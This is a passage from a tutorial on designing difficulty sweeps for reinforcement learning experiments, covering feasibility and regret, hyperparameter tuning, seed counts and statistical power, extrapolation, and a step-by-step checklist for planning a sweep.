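A low score can mean that the agent failed or that the setting makes a high score impossible. To tell these apart, the experimenter can calculate the best possible score at each setting, or at least find one policy that succeeds there. If the best possible score falls as the setting changes, the experimenter can plot regret, the gap between that score and the agent's, beside the raw score. If nobody knows whether an instance is feasible, a score of zero should count as unexplained rather than as a failure of the agent.

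### Several properties changing together

Changing a discrete problem size usually has more side effects than changing a continuous physics setting, because the input, the set of actions and the horizon often grow together.

A designer who increases a size must also decide what to keep constant. An eight-by-eight frozen lake could have four holes like the smaller lake, which would cover only 6% of it, or keep the same share of holes, which would require 16 holes. Both choices are reasonable, but they may produce different curves.

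Menashe and Stone (2018) explain in *Escape Room* that results are hard to compare when researchers decide separately how to scale a task. For example, one paper may show that its algorithm copes with larger grids, while another shows that its algorithm copes with more crowded ones. They recommend that a benchmark come with its own scaling settings, so that everyone enlarges the task in the same way. Within an experiment, researchers can address the problem by varying one property at a time. To check whether two properties affect each other, they can test every combination of a few values of each.

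### Hyperparameters tuned at one setting

Hyperparameters are values the researcher chooses before training, such as the learning rate, the discount factor and the size of the network. An agent tuned at one difficulty may do badly at another just because its hyperparameters no longer suit the task.

This problem is probably worse for problem sizes, because several hyperparameters depend on the length of the task or the size of the input. With a discount factor of 0.99, a reward of 1 is discounted to 0.37 after 100 steps and to 0.00004 after 1,000. An agent tuned on short tasks could therefore nearly ignore the reward in a long one. Changing the physics can also cause problems, since exploration noise that suits a heavy pendulum may be too strong for a light one.

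Omi and colleagues found that results varied more between hyperparameter choices than between repeated runs of the same choice in 92% of the combinations of algorithm and dataset. Among the best quarter of the choices, the two kinds of variation were about equal, so the extra variation comes mainly from poorly tuned agents. Tuning also reversed the ranking of two algorithms across 49 datasets.

Patterson and colleagues found a similar effect when they repeated a well-known comparison on HalfCheetah, in which SAC had easily beaten an older algorithm, DDPG. With better hyperparameters and no initial phase of random actions for either agent, DDPG did as well as SAC and probably better.

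A sweep can include two curves for each algorithm. The first, measured with fixed hyperparameters, shows how well a single choice works as the task changes. The second, measured with the agent retuned at every setting, shows how much of the decline remains after tuning. Every algorithm should get the same number of tuning trials, and Omi and colleagues suggest 25 to 50 as a practical compromise. If the best value of a hyperparameter lies at the edge of the range searched, that range was probably too narrow. The final scores should come from new runs, because the best of many noisy tuning scores is partly due to luck.

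### Too few seeds

*What Broke & Why* (2026) applies a standard formula for the number of seeds, or repeated training runs, that each of two methods needs. For a 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, it is

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (σ/Δ)² ≈ 15.7 × (σ/Δ)²,

where σ is the standard deviation between seeds and Δ is the difference to detect. In its experiments on training language models, σ was about 5 percentage points. A difference of 5 points then takes 16 seeds per method, 3 points takes 44, and 2 points takes 99.

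The formula assumes well-behaved scores, which reinforcement learning often does not produce. Patterson and colleagues describe a task in which about 5% of DQN's runs go very badly. About 60% of the time, a set of ten runs will include no such failures, and the experimenter will then overestimate the average and underestimate the spread. Tomilin and colleagues used ten seeds because their confidence intervals narrowed quickly up to five seeds and slowly after that. But even a narrow interval can miss the true average if the sample contains none of the rare failures.

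Jordan and colleagues tested such intervals by running each of eight algorithms about 334,000 times on each of 14 simple tasks. For overall scores across tasks, they advise against relying on the usual resampling method with fewer than 100 seeds per algorithm on each task. Identifying the best algorithm could take 1,000 or more seeds per algorithm on each task, unless one algorithm was clearly ahead on every task.

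Tests across problem sizes again need more runs, particularly near the size where an agent starts to fail, because the agent often either solves the task or learns nothing in a given run. If 40% of one method's runs succeed and 60% of another's do, the formula gives about 95 runs per method to detect even this 20-point difference.

Pairing can reduce the number of runs needed to compare two methods. The experimenter gives both methods the same seed, so that they face the same starting positions, and analyses the difference between their scores. *When Does Pairing Seeds Reduce Variance?* (2025) explains that this helps only if the scores tend to rise and fall together. With a correlation of 0.5, pairing halves the number of seeds needed. Patterson and colleagues recommend separate seeds for the agent and the environment, because networks of different sizes use different amounts of randomness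 before the first episode, which could otherwise change the starting positions.

Runs at different difficulty settings can sometimes share starting conditions. A light robot and a heavy one can start from the same position with the same initial network, but a larger maze needs a new layout and sometimes a larger network.

Comparing methods at more settings also makes a false difference more likely. If an experimenter compares two equally good methods at nine settings, with a 5% error rate each time, the chance of at least one false difference is about 37%, assuming the tests are independent. Dividing the error rate for each test by nine corrects for this but requires more seeds. An experimenter who does not need to know exactly where the difference occurs can instead run a single test of the overall trend, which requires fewer seeds.

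### Beyond the tested range

Method A's perfect record up to width 20 did not predict its failure at 22. The recurrent agent that remembered cues for about 30 steps and then fell to chance is a real example of such a sudden failure. Extrapolating is more tempting with problem sizes than with physical settings, because problem sizes often have no natural maximum and the sizes of practical interest may be impractical to test. Physical settings usually have a plausible range that an experimenter can cover completely, although performance can drop just as abruptly slightly outside it.

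A difficulty curve measured after short training may rank algorithms differently from one measured after long training. *Principled Analysis of Deep Reinforcement Learning Evaluation and Design Paradigms* (Korkmaz, 2026) compares Atari algorithms after 200 million frames and after 100,000 interactions. Algorithms that learn the whole distribution of returns had set the standard in long training. In the short test, a simpler design from 2016 did much better than several of them, although many studies of short training had left it out of their comparisons. Korkmaz also proves, for a simplified class of tasks, that a smaller model can have less regret than a larger one early in training and more regret later.

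Researchers can test an extrapolation by keeping the largest sizes out of the main sweep, writing down a prediction for them from the smaller ones, and then running them. A correct prediction makes further extrapolation more plausible but cannot rule out a failure at the next size. An explanation of the curve, such as the link between the training window and the memory cutoff, is a better reason to extrapolate.

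### Continuous settings and problem sizes compared

| Property | Continuous settings | Problem sizes |
|---|---|---|
| Resolution | The designer can add values wherever the curve is steep | Whole steps only, and one step can greatly change the task |
| Direction of difficulty | Often unclear, since a value can be too low or too high | Larger is usually harder, unless something else changes too |
| Transfer of a trained policy | The policy can usually run at the new value | The policy often needs a network that accepts inputs of different sizes |
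| Upper limit | Physics often sets one, and it can be hard to spot | Often none except computing time |
| Link to theory | Equations of motion can give exact thresholds in simple tasks | Learning theory often expresses cost in terms of states, actions and horizon |
| Realism | Matches variation in the world, such as loads, floors and lighting | Matches work that grows, such as longer routes, but many tests are puzzles |

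### Designing a sweep

1. Decide whether to measure learning, with a retraining sweep, or transfer, with a fixed-policy test.
2. Choose one setting and list everything that changes with it, including the input, the horizon and the best possible score. Hold constant whatever you can.
3. Check that every instance is feasible.
4. Run a pilot over a wide range, with a random policy and the best known policy for comparison. Find where scores leave the ceiling and where they reach the floor.
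5. Fix the range, the spacing and the expected result before the main runs. Base the range on the intended use as well as the pilot, so that it does not simply favour one method. (Packer and colleagues' hand-chosen physics ranges show how much this choice can shape a result.) For sizes, equal ratios such as 10, 14, 20, 28 and 40 cover a wide range with few runs.
6. Give every algorithm the same tuning budget, and tune at more than one setting. Castro recommends separate games for tuning and evaluation, and the same principle applies to settings.
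7. Choose the number of seeds. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) suggests a pilot of about ten paired runs to estimate how much the difference between two methods varies. The experimenter then decides on the smallest difference that would matter and calculates how many runs it takes to detect.
8. Add up the cost. Two methods at nine settings with 16 seeds each require 288 training runs, before any tuning. If that is too many, drop a method or ask a narrower question instead of cutting the seeds.
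9. Plot the whole curve for each method, with confidence intervals and the individual runs. State the range, the amount of training and the tuning budget beside any average.
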